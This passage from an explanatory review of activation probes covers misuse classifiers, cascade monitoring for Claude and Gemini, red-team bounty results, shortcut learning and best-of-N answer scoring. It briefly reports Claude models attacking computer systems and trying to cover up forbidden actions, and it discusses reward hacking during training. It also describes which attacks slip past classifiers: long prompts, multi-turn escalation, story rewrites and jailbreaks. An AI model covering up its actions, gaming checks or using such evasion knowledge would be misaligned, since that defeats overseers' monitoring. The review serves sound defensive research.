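The error stays the same when r = 1 and shrinks by 29% when r = 0, which makes a great difference at a low false positive rate. The table assumes that errors are normally distributed and that harmful texts score four standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average. The threshold always gives a false positive rate of 0.1%.

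| Correlation between errors | Harmful texts caught by the average |
|---|---|
| 1 (same as either classifier alone) | 82% |
| 0.9 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 0 | 99.5% |

Combining two equally good classifiers can help very little or a great deal, depending on whether they fail on the same texts.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Their two separate classifiers combined did modestly better than the better one alone. Combining the probe with Haiku 4.5 worked substantially better than using either alone, and better than the pair of separate classifiers, which takes more compute to run. On the recorded attacks, the probe's ranking agreed less with Haiku 4.5's than the two separate classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Agreement measures shared mistakes only indirectly, since two classifiers also agree wherever both are right.

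The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used for testing, which gives every combination a slight advantage. This hardly matters for the pairing of the probe with Haiku 4.5, because equal weights were close to the best.

It is less clear why the probe fails on different texts from the separate classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues suggest that it uses signals in the activations that those classifiers don't pick up. But it was also trained on graded scores from a classifier made from Claude Sonnet 4, instead of the usual "harmful" or "harmless" labels. A probe trained on the usual labels performed about as well, but we can't tell from that whether its mistakes differed as much from those of the separate classifiers.

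The high-stakes study supports the general point with different models. Adding a retrained 1B Gemma to the probe improved the results, even though Gemma alone did worse than the probe. The prompted 70B Llama, the strongest classifier in the study, was the only one whose best performance didn't improve when combined with the probe, though the cascade of the two came close to that performance with a fraction of the compute.

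### The whole system under attack

The system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the probe twice. It reads every exchange and decides which ones go to a classifier made from Haiku 4.5. For those, the system then combines the logits of both:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives a logit of 1 and the classifier gives −3, the combined logit is −0.8, for a score of 0.31. If the classifier gives 2 instead, the combined logit is 1.45 and the score is 0.81. In the month-long test on real traffic described in the first section, the probe forwarded 5.5% of the traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the forwarded exchanges.

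The table compares this system with three earlier ones that don't reuse the language model's activations. The oldest reads requests and answers separately, while an exchange classifier reads each answer together with its request. Compute is shown relative to the oldest system.

| System | Relative cost | Refusals per million requests | Serious weaknesses found | Red-teaming queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
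| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 730 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 380 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 360 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 500 | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier, but reusing activations accounts for only part of this reduction. The cascade of two separate classifiers had already cut compute by a factor of 5.4, largely because of newer classifiers and more efficient software. The probe cut it by a further factor of eight, which can be broken down using the cascade formula. The first classifier had used 77% of the older cascade's compute, or about 21.4 of the 27.8 points. Replacing it with a probe that uses almost no compute leaves 6.4 points. The share of traffic sent to the second stage also fell from about 10% to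 5.5%, which reduces the 6.4 points to 3.5.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cite an overhead of 23% for the first published version of Anthropic's classifiers. If the oldest system in the table has about the same overhead, the final one adds roughly 0.8% to the cost of running Claude.

The probe did not reduce refusals. The researchers compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the first published version, but their own rebuilt version of that design refused only 0.073% of requests. Both systems in the middle of the table refused fewer requests than the one with the probe. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different periods, but it fits with the probe's higher flag rate on harmless scientific requests.

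To test security, Anthropic offered red-teamers up to $35,000 for a method that would extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. In the table, a weakness is serious if one method drew answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover, and no method that worked on all eight questions. This is the only one of the comparisons in which people attacked a system containing a probe.

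Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call the new system the most robust of the four, but one weakness is too few to establish that. At the older cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 1.7 serious weaknesses on average. If discoveries are independent, the chance of finding one or none would have been about half at that rate, and about 12% even at the oldest system's rate. The result is better evidence that the probe did little harm. If the new system had been three times as easy to get past as the older cascade, the chance of finding so few weaknesses would have been only about 3%.

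These results also come from a bounty programme, whose participants were not the most determined attackers. No participant found a method against the older cascade that worked on all eight questions at that level of detail, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The researchers also found that faults in the surrounding software could let attackers through, however good the classifiers were.

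### How laboratories read activations now

Google and Anthropic both use probes to detect misuse of their models, but a cascade doesn't require activations. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5 in 2025 began with a small, fast classifier that determined whether a text was about biology, and ran a more compute-intensive one only if it was. Unlike Anthropic's probe, which detects harm, this first classifier detects a topic.

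Probes are well suited to detecting misuse because the developer knows in advance what to look for and can generate tens of thousands of examples. McKenzie and colleagues point out that each additional concept needs its own training data, and that developers won't train a probe for a risk they have overlooked.

Some tools translate an activation into a short text description without a fixed question, such as the natural language autoencoders described in the third section. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English requests in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on Russian as the user's real first language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. A probe could have found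 this only if someone had already suspected it and collected examples.

The Jacobian lens is a simpler translator. It uses a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how much a small change in each entry of an activation would change what the model computes later. Averaging these tables over many positions in many texts gives one matrix per layer, which converts an activation into a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version. They sort the activations into clusters, compute a separate Jacobian for each, and combine these with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, which they present as preliminary, the new lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

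A translation has no threshold or false positive rate of its own, so a person or another language model has to read it and decide whether it is cause for concern. The descriptions from an autoencoder are often wrong in their details, and they take far more computation than a probe's score. A full-sized copy of the base model writes them, so a 100-token description takes about as much computation as 100 tokens of the base model's own output. Describing one activation in every hundred would roughly double the computation needed to run the model. The lens takes much less because it needs only a matrix for each layer.

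Despite these drawbacks, Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations. In the statement of December 3, 2026, Lindsey says that they can catch problems that a monitor of the model's written output would miss, but are not yet reliable enough as a primary line of defence. His team also uses interpretability to investigate misconduct after the fact, for instance when Claude models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. An investigation can use much more computation per transcript than a live monitor because it covers only a few suspicious transcripts rather than every conversation.

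This caution is consistent with using a probe in the system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the two kinds of monitor serve different purposes. The probe screens for harmful requests and answers, which people can recognise by reading them, so Anthropic can measure how many it misses. The newer monitors are supposed to reveal a model's unwritten reasoning. There are few confirmed examples of such reasoning, and often no independent way to check whether a monitor's output is correct.

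Reward hacking, or gaming an automatic check, falls somewhere in between. It often leaves evidence in the transcript, but there may be too many transcripts to read. Goodfire mentions that Anthropic's investigation of its recent security incidents covered 481 million transcripts. A cascade that passed on only 5.5% of them would leave 26 million for the second stage. Goodfire proposes running its probes during training, so that developers can pause a run while the model is cheating and fix the tasks that encourage cheating.

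## When do these classifiers fail on new kinds of input?

A classifier can do very well on texts that resemble its training examples and still fail on others. Chatbot users paste in whole code repositories, spread one request over several messages or present it as part of a story, and the training set may contain nothing similar. This difference between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift. Kramár and colleagues focused on this problem in their study of Gemini.

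### From short prompts to very long ones

The probes use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. These requests are hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask about the same weaknesses. The training set had about 3,200 texts, nearly all short prompts. Only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

The researchers then tested the probes on nine kinds of text. Four were harmless: ordinary short requests about coding, ordinary requests buried in very long prompts, short questions about security, and conversations about security that never turn malicious. The last two are hard negatives, meaning harmless examples that look like harmful ones. One example asks how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

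The other five kinds were attacks: short ones, very long ones, conversations that began innocently and then escalated, short attacks altered with published jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), and other short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. The researchers used a model to check that each story still drew a harmful answer, since rewriting could have made the request harmless.

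The harmless long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, almost all of them code from public repositories. The long attacks are similar but include a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. For comparison, the researchers also prompted three Gemini models to act as separate classifiers on the same texts.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Harmless security conversations flagged | Weighted error |
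|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the mean | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 8.2% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.3% | 3.53% |
| Moving-average probe | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 75.4% | 8.63% |
| Rolling-means attention probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 11.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 4.9% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 14.8% | 3.71% |
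| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 19.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 13.1% | 2.21% |

The mean probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of long ones because of the dilution described in the fourth section. Dilution also affected the attention probe, which missed 88% of the long attacks after training on short texts. The same design missed 1.3% once the training set included long texts, which shows that the training data was the problem. Training with long texts took 22 times the resources.

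The rolling-means probe, which the researchers chose for their later experiments, missed 3% of the long attacks even though it was trained only on short texts. Its score depends only on the highest-scoring ten-token window, so the surrounding code doesn't lower it. In this case, improving the probe's design helped almost as much as training on long texts.

Keeping the highest score causes more false alarms on long texts. Suppose each non-overlapping window of ten tokens independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold by accident. A harmless prompt of 100 tokens then triggers a false alarm about once in 10,000 times. A harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has 90,000 windows, so its chance of triggering one is 59%. One version of the MultiMax probe, with 20 heads, caught all of the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the ordinary long requests.

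The moving-average probe has a similar weakness. It missed few attacks of any kind, but it flagged 14% of ordinary long requests and 75% of the harmless conversations about security. All the published rates for those conversations are multiples of 1/61, so the set probably has only 61 conversations, and the probe flagged 46. Even with so few examples, the false positive rate is clearly too high for a service that security professionals use.

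No design solved the other shifts. The rolling-means probe missed 9% of plain short attacks but 26% of the multi-turn attacks and 42% of the stories. It missed only 2.4% of the published jailbreaks, while the mean probe missed 70%.

### A single score for nine tests

To rank the classifiers, Kramár and colleagues combine the nine error rates into one:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

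The stated weights are 50 for each set of ordinary requests, 2 for each set of hard negatives and 5 for each set of attacks, but the published totals match a weight of 2 for attacks. With a weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash's total would rise from the published 2.04% to 3.1% and the selected probe's from 2.6% to 4.2%, so Flash would still be ahead.

The paper's results table also contradicts its text, where Kramár and colleagues write that a variant of their rolling-means probe outperforms all the language models. In the table, that variant has an error of 2.50%, behind both Flash and Pro. The claim may be left over from an earlier draft, which gave missed attacks a fifth of their present weight. In a second table that uses the older weights, the best probe does come first, with an error of 0.87%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The ranking therefore depends on how much weight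 an operator gives missed attacks relative to false alarms.

The difference is also within the margin of error. For the probes, the 95% intervals show how much the result would vary if the researchers trained another hundred copies from new random starting points and again kept the best one. For the language models, they reflect the limited number of test examples. Most of the intervals overlap. The results support the claim that a good probe does about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but they don't show which is better.

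### Sending the uncertain cases to Flash

The same study tested a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts a request if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and treats it as an attack if the score is above the upper one. Only the requests in between go to a prompted language model. This differs from the cascade in Claude, where a high score leads to a second check.

A cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about 1/50 of the cost. By the cost formula in the previous section, about 2% of requests would reach Flash at that cost, if they are of average length. The error was lowest when Flash received about 8% of requests. Sending it more increased the error, because Flash's wrong answers then replaced some correct answers from the probe.

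These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers tried different thresholds directly on the test data. The intervals are wide here too. As in other cascades, an attack that the probe scores very low never reaches the second classifier, and an unfamiliar kind of attack can easily score that low.

### Shortcuts

A change in length is visible, and an operator can test for it. A harder problem is shortcut learning, in which a probe learns the wrong property during training. For example, if all the harmful training examples are questions and all the harmless ones are instructions, a probe can separate them perfectly by their grammar.

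Each training step changes the probe's weights in proportion to the difference between the label and the score, as described in the first section. Once grammar alone brings a harmful question's score to 0.99, that difference is 0.01, and training barely changes the weights. Even if the activations represent harm perfectly well, training then does little to make the probe use that information.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token's activation in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using one public collection of harmless prompts and one of harmful prompts. The probes were right on at least 98% of held-out prompts from the same two collections, but they recognised only between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

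For Llama-3.1-70B, one probe's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on HarmBench. The same probe flagged 5% of harmless prompts from an unfamiliar collection, about ten times the rate for harmful ones, so moving the threshold is unlikely to repair it. A plausible explanation is that its harmful training examples came from a collection of forbidden questions and its harmless ones from a collection of instructions, while HarmBench prompts are mostly worded as instructions.

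To test whether wording was responsible, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless sentences as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the sentences without changing their meaning, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Since the meaning stayed the same, the change in classification must come from the wording.

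Single words also caused false alarms. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on the original collections. The information was evidently available to the model, and the probe had not learned to use it. (The models did not have to judge the bread-type sentences, so we don't know whether they would have passed that test.)

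The experiments of Wang and colleagues don't support their general conclusion that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. They trained each probe on only two collections, with at most 500 prompts from each, and nothing in that data distinguished harm from the style of the collection. Using another layer or replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network made little difference, as one would expect if the data caused the problem. The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues, trained on more varied synthetic messages, held up much better on unfamiliar collections.

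### What the words alone can predict

A text-only baseline is a simple classifier that uses the words but no activations. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which counts how often each word or short phrase occurs in harmful and in harmless training examples and multiplies the resulting odds. Its accuracy on familiar collections was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. The probes may not have relied on the same words, but testing them on those collections can't distinguish a probe that detects harm from one that detects vocabulary.

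A probe that clearly beats such a baseline uses more than vocabulary, but it may still rely on a shortcut. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a physics problem that asks for the kinetic energy of a moving object and also mentions the laboratory's floor area, which is irrelevant to the answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly whatever the floor area, but its confidence fell when the area rose from 10 to 80 square metres.

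The researchers wrote four versions of each problem, with software to verify that the correct answer stayed the same. They called a problem sensitive if changing the irrelevant detail cut the model's probability for the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65. A probe then had to predict from the activations at the end of the prompt which of 135 problems were sensitive. These are the results for problems that the classifiers had not seen in training:

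| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the starting embeddings | 0.567 |
| Classifier on the words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Classifier on the uncertainty of the next token | 0.727 |
| Probe on layer 18 | 0.760 |
| Probe trained to predict wrong answers | 0.766 |

The layer-18 probe beat the word-based predictor by 0.11, a success by the usual standard, but it beat the third predictor by only 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). Layer 18 also had a small advantage because it was selected as the best of 28 layers on this same test. The third predictor needs only the probabilities that the model already computes for the next token. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a probe with the strongest alternative that needs little extra compute, fitting both to the same labels and scoring them on the same examples.

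The probe's errors suggest that it had learned to recognise types of problem. Its most confident false alarms were problems of the same type as sensitive ones, but they lacked what usually made such problems sensitive, an irrelevant number close to the answer.

A test on 15 new problems suggests the same thing. A probe from layer 16 reached an AUROC of 0.820 across all 15, but only 0.67 and 0.69 within the two types of problem tested. The overall figure also counts pairs of problems from different types. If one type is sensitive more often and the probe scores all its problems higher, the probe will rank most of those pairs correctly even if it can't distinguish problems of the same type. Fifteen problems are too few to measure this precisely, but anyone can run the same check by computing the AUROC within each topic as well as overall.

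It is unknown whether the probe would work in another area of physics. It scored 0.750 when the researchers left entire areas out of training, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored that high about 37% of the time.

### What helps

The most direct remedy is to train on data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) does this for chemical weapons. A language model combined each rule about forbidden chemistry with an invented user and a situation, such as a role-play or an appeal to authority. For every combination, it wrote one harmful request and one legitimate question on a related topic. Expert vocabulary and role-play then occur equally often in the harmful and legitimate examples, so neither helps the probe tell them apart.

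Hard negatives reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. He and colleagues point out that Anthropic's earlier probes were trained on many harmless biology texts, yet single words could still trigger them. One probe flagged a novelist who had suggested "Neo-Ebola" while looking for a believable name for a fictional disease. The researchers attribute this to the loss described in the fourth section, which lets the highest-scoring window of 16 tokens dominate. They instead averaged the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows and added a penalty when scores varied sharply within a harmless exchange.

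On two biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the first change raised the area under the curve on a logarithmic scale from 65% to 79%, and the penalty raised it to 82%. The eight windows may overlap, so they can cover as few as 23 tokens. The method still detects fairly short harmful passages, but it doesn't guarantee that the evidence comes from different parts of the text. It also failed on conversations about Plague Inc., a game about spreading a disease, where the alarming words continue for many sentences.

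Some shifts need no remedy. He and colleagues trained a probe only on English exchanges, and its AUROC was 0.9988 on English and 0.9966 on other languages, presumably because the base model had learned to represent the same request similarly in different languages. On text in a cipher that the base model couldn't read, the probes performed close to chance. This failure matters less because the base model can't fulfil a request it can't read.

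Choosing among trained probes also requires varied data. Kramár and colleagues chose among their hundred copies of each design using a validation set that contained only short texts. The attention probe they selected had a test error of 3.5%. The best of the hundred had an error of 1.8%, lower than any classifier in the table above, but they could not identify it from the validation set. They suspect that a better mix of validation data would have helped them choose a copy closer to the best one.

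This suggests holding back whole types of text for testing, as well as a random tenth of the examples, which contains the same shortcuts as the rest. A developer could train on short prompts, use some conversations to choose the probe and its threshold, and keep long prompts for the final test. The long prompts must then play no part in any earlier decision. In the Gemini study, the automated search for probe designs received feedback on long texts, so its designs' good results on them are weaker evidence than those of the rolling-means probe.

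### Do separate classifiers cope better?

Separate classifiers can use everything a language model knows, but they also get worse on unfamiliar input. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, missed 11% of the short attacks and 55% of the long ones, far more than the rolling-means probe.

The comparison with the larger Flash is especially clear because Flash and the rolling-means probe missed the same share of short attacks:

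| Kind of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Published jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Multi-turn | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe was better on long texts and known tricks. Flash was better when the harmful meaning emerged only from a whole conversation or story, but it flagged 20% of the harmless security conversations, compared with 11% for the probe. Flash's advantage on stories probably comes from its instructions, which specify what to look for before it reads the text, while the probe can use only what the model computes in order to answer. Greater knowledge can't explain the advantage, because the probe reads the activations of the same model.

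A separate classifier trained on examples can learn the same shortcuts as a probe. To test this in biology, He and colleagues combined 64 alarming biological terms with innocent purposes such as crossword clues, translations and corrections of typing errors, and kept 448 prompts that a language model rated as clearly harmless. All the probes did worse on these than on the ordinary biology tests, and the performance of a language model fine-tuned as a classifier fell by about as much. In chemistry, where only the training data were synthetic, their probe on Llama-3.1-8B did better than the fine-tuned classifier, 76% against 66% on the logarithmic measure. On the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues, the classifier did better than the probe, 74% against 67%.

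Prompted models aren't trained on the classification data, so they avoid learning shortcuts from it, but they are also harder to correct. Kramár and colleagues wrote eight alternative prompts for their Gemini classifiers, some aimed at specific mistakes, but none reduced both missed attacks and false alarms compared with the original. A probe that misses a new kind of attack can learn from examples of it, as the attention probe did with long texts.

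## Can activations show which of a model's answers is best?

A language model that picks its words partly at random can give different answers to the same question, and on a hard question some will be right and others wrong. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers, a reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. According to *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), the score may represent what people prefer or whether an answer is correct. Most work on scoring answers from activations concerns correctness.

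### Reward heads and value heads

An ordinary reward model is itself a language model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took a copy of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and put a new linear layer, called a reward head, on its final hidden state. The head outputs a single number r. They asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a text, then trained the copy to give that continuation the highest r. Many later reward models learn from pairs of answers instead:

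loss = −ln(sigmoid(r_better − r_worse))

With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, for example, the loss is 0.31.

A reward head has the same form as a linear probe, w·h + b, but it reads different activations. Training a reward model usually changes the whole copy of the language model as well as the head, and the copy then has to read each finished answer as text. The reward model is therefore a separate classifier, even if the copy started out identical to the model that wrote the answer. A head on the answering model's own activations leaves that model unchanged and uses vectors it already computed while writing.

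Scoring answers from activations saves a lot of computation because a separate reward model would otherwise have to read all N answers. A 7-billion-parameter reward model needs almost 90% as many operations to read 64 answers as an 8-billion-parameter model needs to write them, although reading takes less time.

A value head also outputs one number, but it uses an unfinished text to predict how much reward the finished text will earn. Reinforcement learning uses this prediction to work out which parts of an answer helped. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a value head to predict whether a model could answer a question, which *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) cites as an early use of value heads to predict correctness.

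Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally keeps four models in memory: the policy, a frozen copy that limits how far the policy drifts, the reward model and the value model. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) combines them in Hydra-RLHF, which has one body with a language head and a reward head. Two sets of small added matrices (LoRA) turn the body into the policy or the value model, and switching them off restores the frozen copy and the reward model. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama, the model weights took 16 GB of memory, compared with 53 GB for a version that used LoRA but kept four models. With GPT-4 as the judge, Hydra-RLHF won 55.5% of its comparisons on average and the four-model version won 50.7%. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the four-model version did better, winning 56.6% to Hydra-RLHF's 52.3%.

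Hydra-RLHF mainly saves memory rather than reusing activations, because the policy and the value model have different added matrices and each needs its own pass through the body. Santacroce and colleagues also tried a version with one set of added matrices for both, in which the value head reads the policy's activations. This version was faster but won only 46.5% of its comparisons. They suspect that combining the two made an already unstable training method worse.

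### SWIFT

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, left the answering model frozen and trained only a small scorer, called SWIFT. For each token t of an answer, it joins the activations from all layers into one vector h_t and computes two numbers, a gate g_t and a reward r_t:

g_t = sigmoid(a·h_t + c)

r_t = v·h_t + d

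The score of the whole answer is the average of the rewards, weighted by the gates:

R = (g_1·r_1 + … + g_T·r_T) / (g_1 + … + g_T)

In Llama-3.1-8B, h_t has 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 entries, counting the starting embeddings as a layer. The two weight vectors and two offsets have 270,338 parameters in total, while a typical separate reward model has about 7 billion.

Suppose the model has written two answers of three tokens each, and the gates happen to be the same in both:

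| Token | Gate | Reward in answer A | Reward in answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | −2 | 2 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0.9 | 3 | −1 |

Answer A scores (−0.2 + 0.5 + 2.7) / 1.5 = 2.0, and answer B scores (0.2 + 0.5 − 0.9) / 1.5 = −0.13, so best-of-2 picks A. Without the gates, both would average 0.67. The gates give little weight to most of an answer, so SWIFT's score depends mainly on the tokens where right and wrong answers differ.

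For each task, Guo and colleagues had the model answer 6,000 questions eight times each and labelled each answer by checking its final result against the answer key. They then trained SWIFT with the usual logistic loss on R. Removing the gates lowered its average accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, from 57.5% to 54.8%.

The tokens that raise or lower the score most tend to be numbers, words such as "answer", and the marker that ends the model's turn. In one wrong solution, the end marker's gate times its reward was −18.6, far larger in magnitude than for any other token. The activation at that marker can reflect the entire solution, so SWIFT may rely more on an overall judgment of the solution available at the end than on following the individual steps.

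### How fair is the comparison?

On 500 MATH problems, Llama-3.1-8B was right 47.2% of the time with a single answer. Accuracy rose to 62.6% when SWIFT chose among 64 answers, and to 53.4% with the best of the separate reward models. This is the most favourable to SWIFT of the nine MATH comparisons, which cover three base models and three numbers of answers to choose from. With Ministral-8B and 64 answers, SWIFT's lead was 1.2 points, or six problems.

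SWIFT also had an advantage in its training. Guo and colleagues trained a new SWIFT for every combination of task and base model, while the six separate reward models were general products. Four of the six had seen training data from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but none had trained on these particular models' answers. The researchers therefore fine-tuned one of them, the 7-billion-parameter Eurus, on the same questions and answers. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over the three base models and over 4, 16 and 64 answers:

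| Task | Best general reward model | Fine-tuned Eurus | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.9 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | 85.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| Multiple-choice algebra | 70.2 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Code comprehension | 62.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| Everyday situations | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.8 |

SWIFT still comes first, 0.6 to 8 points ahead of the fine-tuned Eurus. But the fine-tuning may have been too weak. It trained only small matrices added to the model, and it raised Eurus's average by just 0.1 points on MATH, compared with 21 points on the algebra questions. The table shows that a tiny scorer can match or beat a large one when both learn from the same few thousand questions, but not that it would beat a well-trained large reward model.

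A separate reward model can also get worse as N grows. On MATH with Ministral-8B, accuracy using the reward model Starling-7B fell from 53.8% with four answers to 47.0% with 64, below the 51.0% for a single answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that reward models are generally accurate only on typical answers, and that picking the highest-scoring answer selects unusual ones whose scores are too high. If 2% of answers are wrong but score above every right one, a set of four has an 8% chance of containing such an answer, and a set of 64 has a 73% chance. SWIFT's accuracy usually improved as N grew, but on Llama-3.2-3B it fell from 54.6% with 16 answers to 53.6% with 64.

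Customers who can't get a model's activations may be able to use a weaker version of SWIFT, which Guo and colleagues trained on the model's logits. Some closed services provide these. When choosing among 64 answers from Llama-3.1-8B, this version scored 55.8% on MATH, still above the best separate reward model.

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) compares a small scorer with a stronger baseline, a 7-billion-parameter reward model specialised in mathematics. The scorer takes the last layer's activation at the end of each reasoning step and passes these vectors through a transformer with about 2 million parameters. It is trained by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. When choosing among eight answers from Qwen3 models, the scorer nearly matched the reward model on GSM8K, but the reward model did better on harder problems, especially those from the AIME competition.

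Li and Zhu also replaced the activations with the text of the solution, and accuracy for the smallest Qwen3 model on GSM8K fell from 86.3% to 82.2%. This is little evidence that text is a worse input in general, because the activations came from a model already trained on language, while the text version started from random weights and had to learn to process language from the training solutions.

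Even good scorers often fail to choose a right answer when there is one. At least one of Llama-3.1-8B's eight answers was right for 87.1% of MATH problems held out from training, but HSRM chose a right one for only 56.8%.

For models that reason at length before answering, ignoring the activations from the reasoning helps. On Qwen3-4B, HSRM's AUROC for telling right from wrong answers to the same question was 0.67 when it used activations from the whole response and 0.88 when it used only those from the final answer. Li and Zhu suggest that activations during the reasoning often reflect mistakes the model later corrects.

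### Hard questions and wrong answers

Many studies report a single AUROC over answers to many different questions. As with the physics problems in the previous section, this figure can be high even if the score can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which best-of-N requires. Suppose a model gets nine of ten answers right on an easy question and one of ten right on a hard one. A score that gives every answer to the easy question the same high value, and every answer to the hard question the same low value, has an AUROC of 0.90, but it can't help choose among the answers to either question. Best-of-N accuracy is a safer measure because it compares only answers to the same question.

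The difference is large for code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, trained probes to predict whether programs written by Qwen3-Coder-30B would pass their tests. A probe on the last token of the program reached an AUROC of 0.895, and one on the last token of the problem, before the model had written any code, reached 0.891. When the researchers compared only programs for the same problem, these figures fell to 0.62 and 0.51. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe given only the problem, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

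The signal was stronger in gpt-oss-20b, where the last-token probe reached 0.78 among programs for the same problem. This dropped to 0.62 when the programming language differed from the one used in training.

This problem also affects comparisons with ordinary reward models. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the pairwise loss, so training with it doesn't make scores comparable between questions. A reward model might rank the answers to each question well and still have a poor AUROC across the answers to all questions.

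*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) reports such an AUROC for Gnosis, which has 5 million parameters and reads the final layer's activations and the attention patterns. On competition mathematics with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, Gnosis reached 0.95, while the better of two 8-billion-parameter reward models reached 0.90. Some of that gap may come from Gnosis detecting hard questions.

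A Gnosis trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model also judged mathematics answers by a related model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for one trained on the larger model itself. The two models' activations have different lengths, so the small model presumably had to be run on the larger one's answers, which loses the advantage of reusing activations that were already computed. The result suggests that much of the signal concerns the question and the answer, and does not depend on information found only inside the answering model.

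### From one task to another

Correctness scores transfer fairly well between sets of math problems. Li and Zhu trained HSRM on GSM8K or MATH alone and tested it on OlympiadBench, a much harder set. It beat a text-based scorer with 55 million parameters at every Qwen3 size and came close to the 7-billion-parameter specialist. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe used to decide when a model should give up on a problem transferred between GSM8K and OlympiadBench in both directions with only a small loss.

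Results are less encouraging for factual questions, where probes trained on one dataset can fail on another. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On three other datasets, their AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66. On a fourth, HaluEval, it was between 0.18 and 0.47, meaning the probes tended to rate wrong answers above right ones. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the activations did contain the information, but in a direction almost at right angles to the one learned from TruthfulQA. The paper recommends training on several datasets at once.

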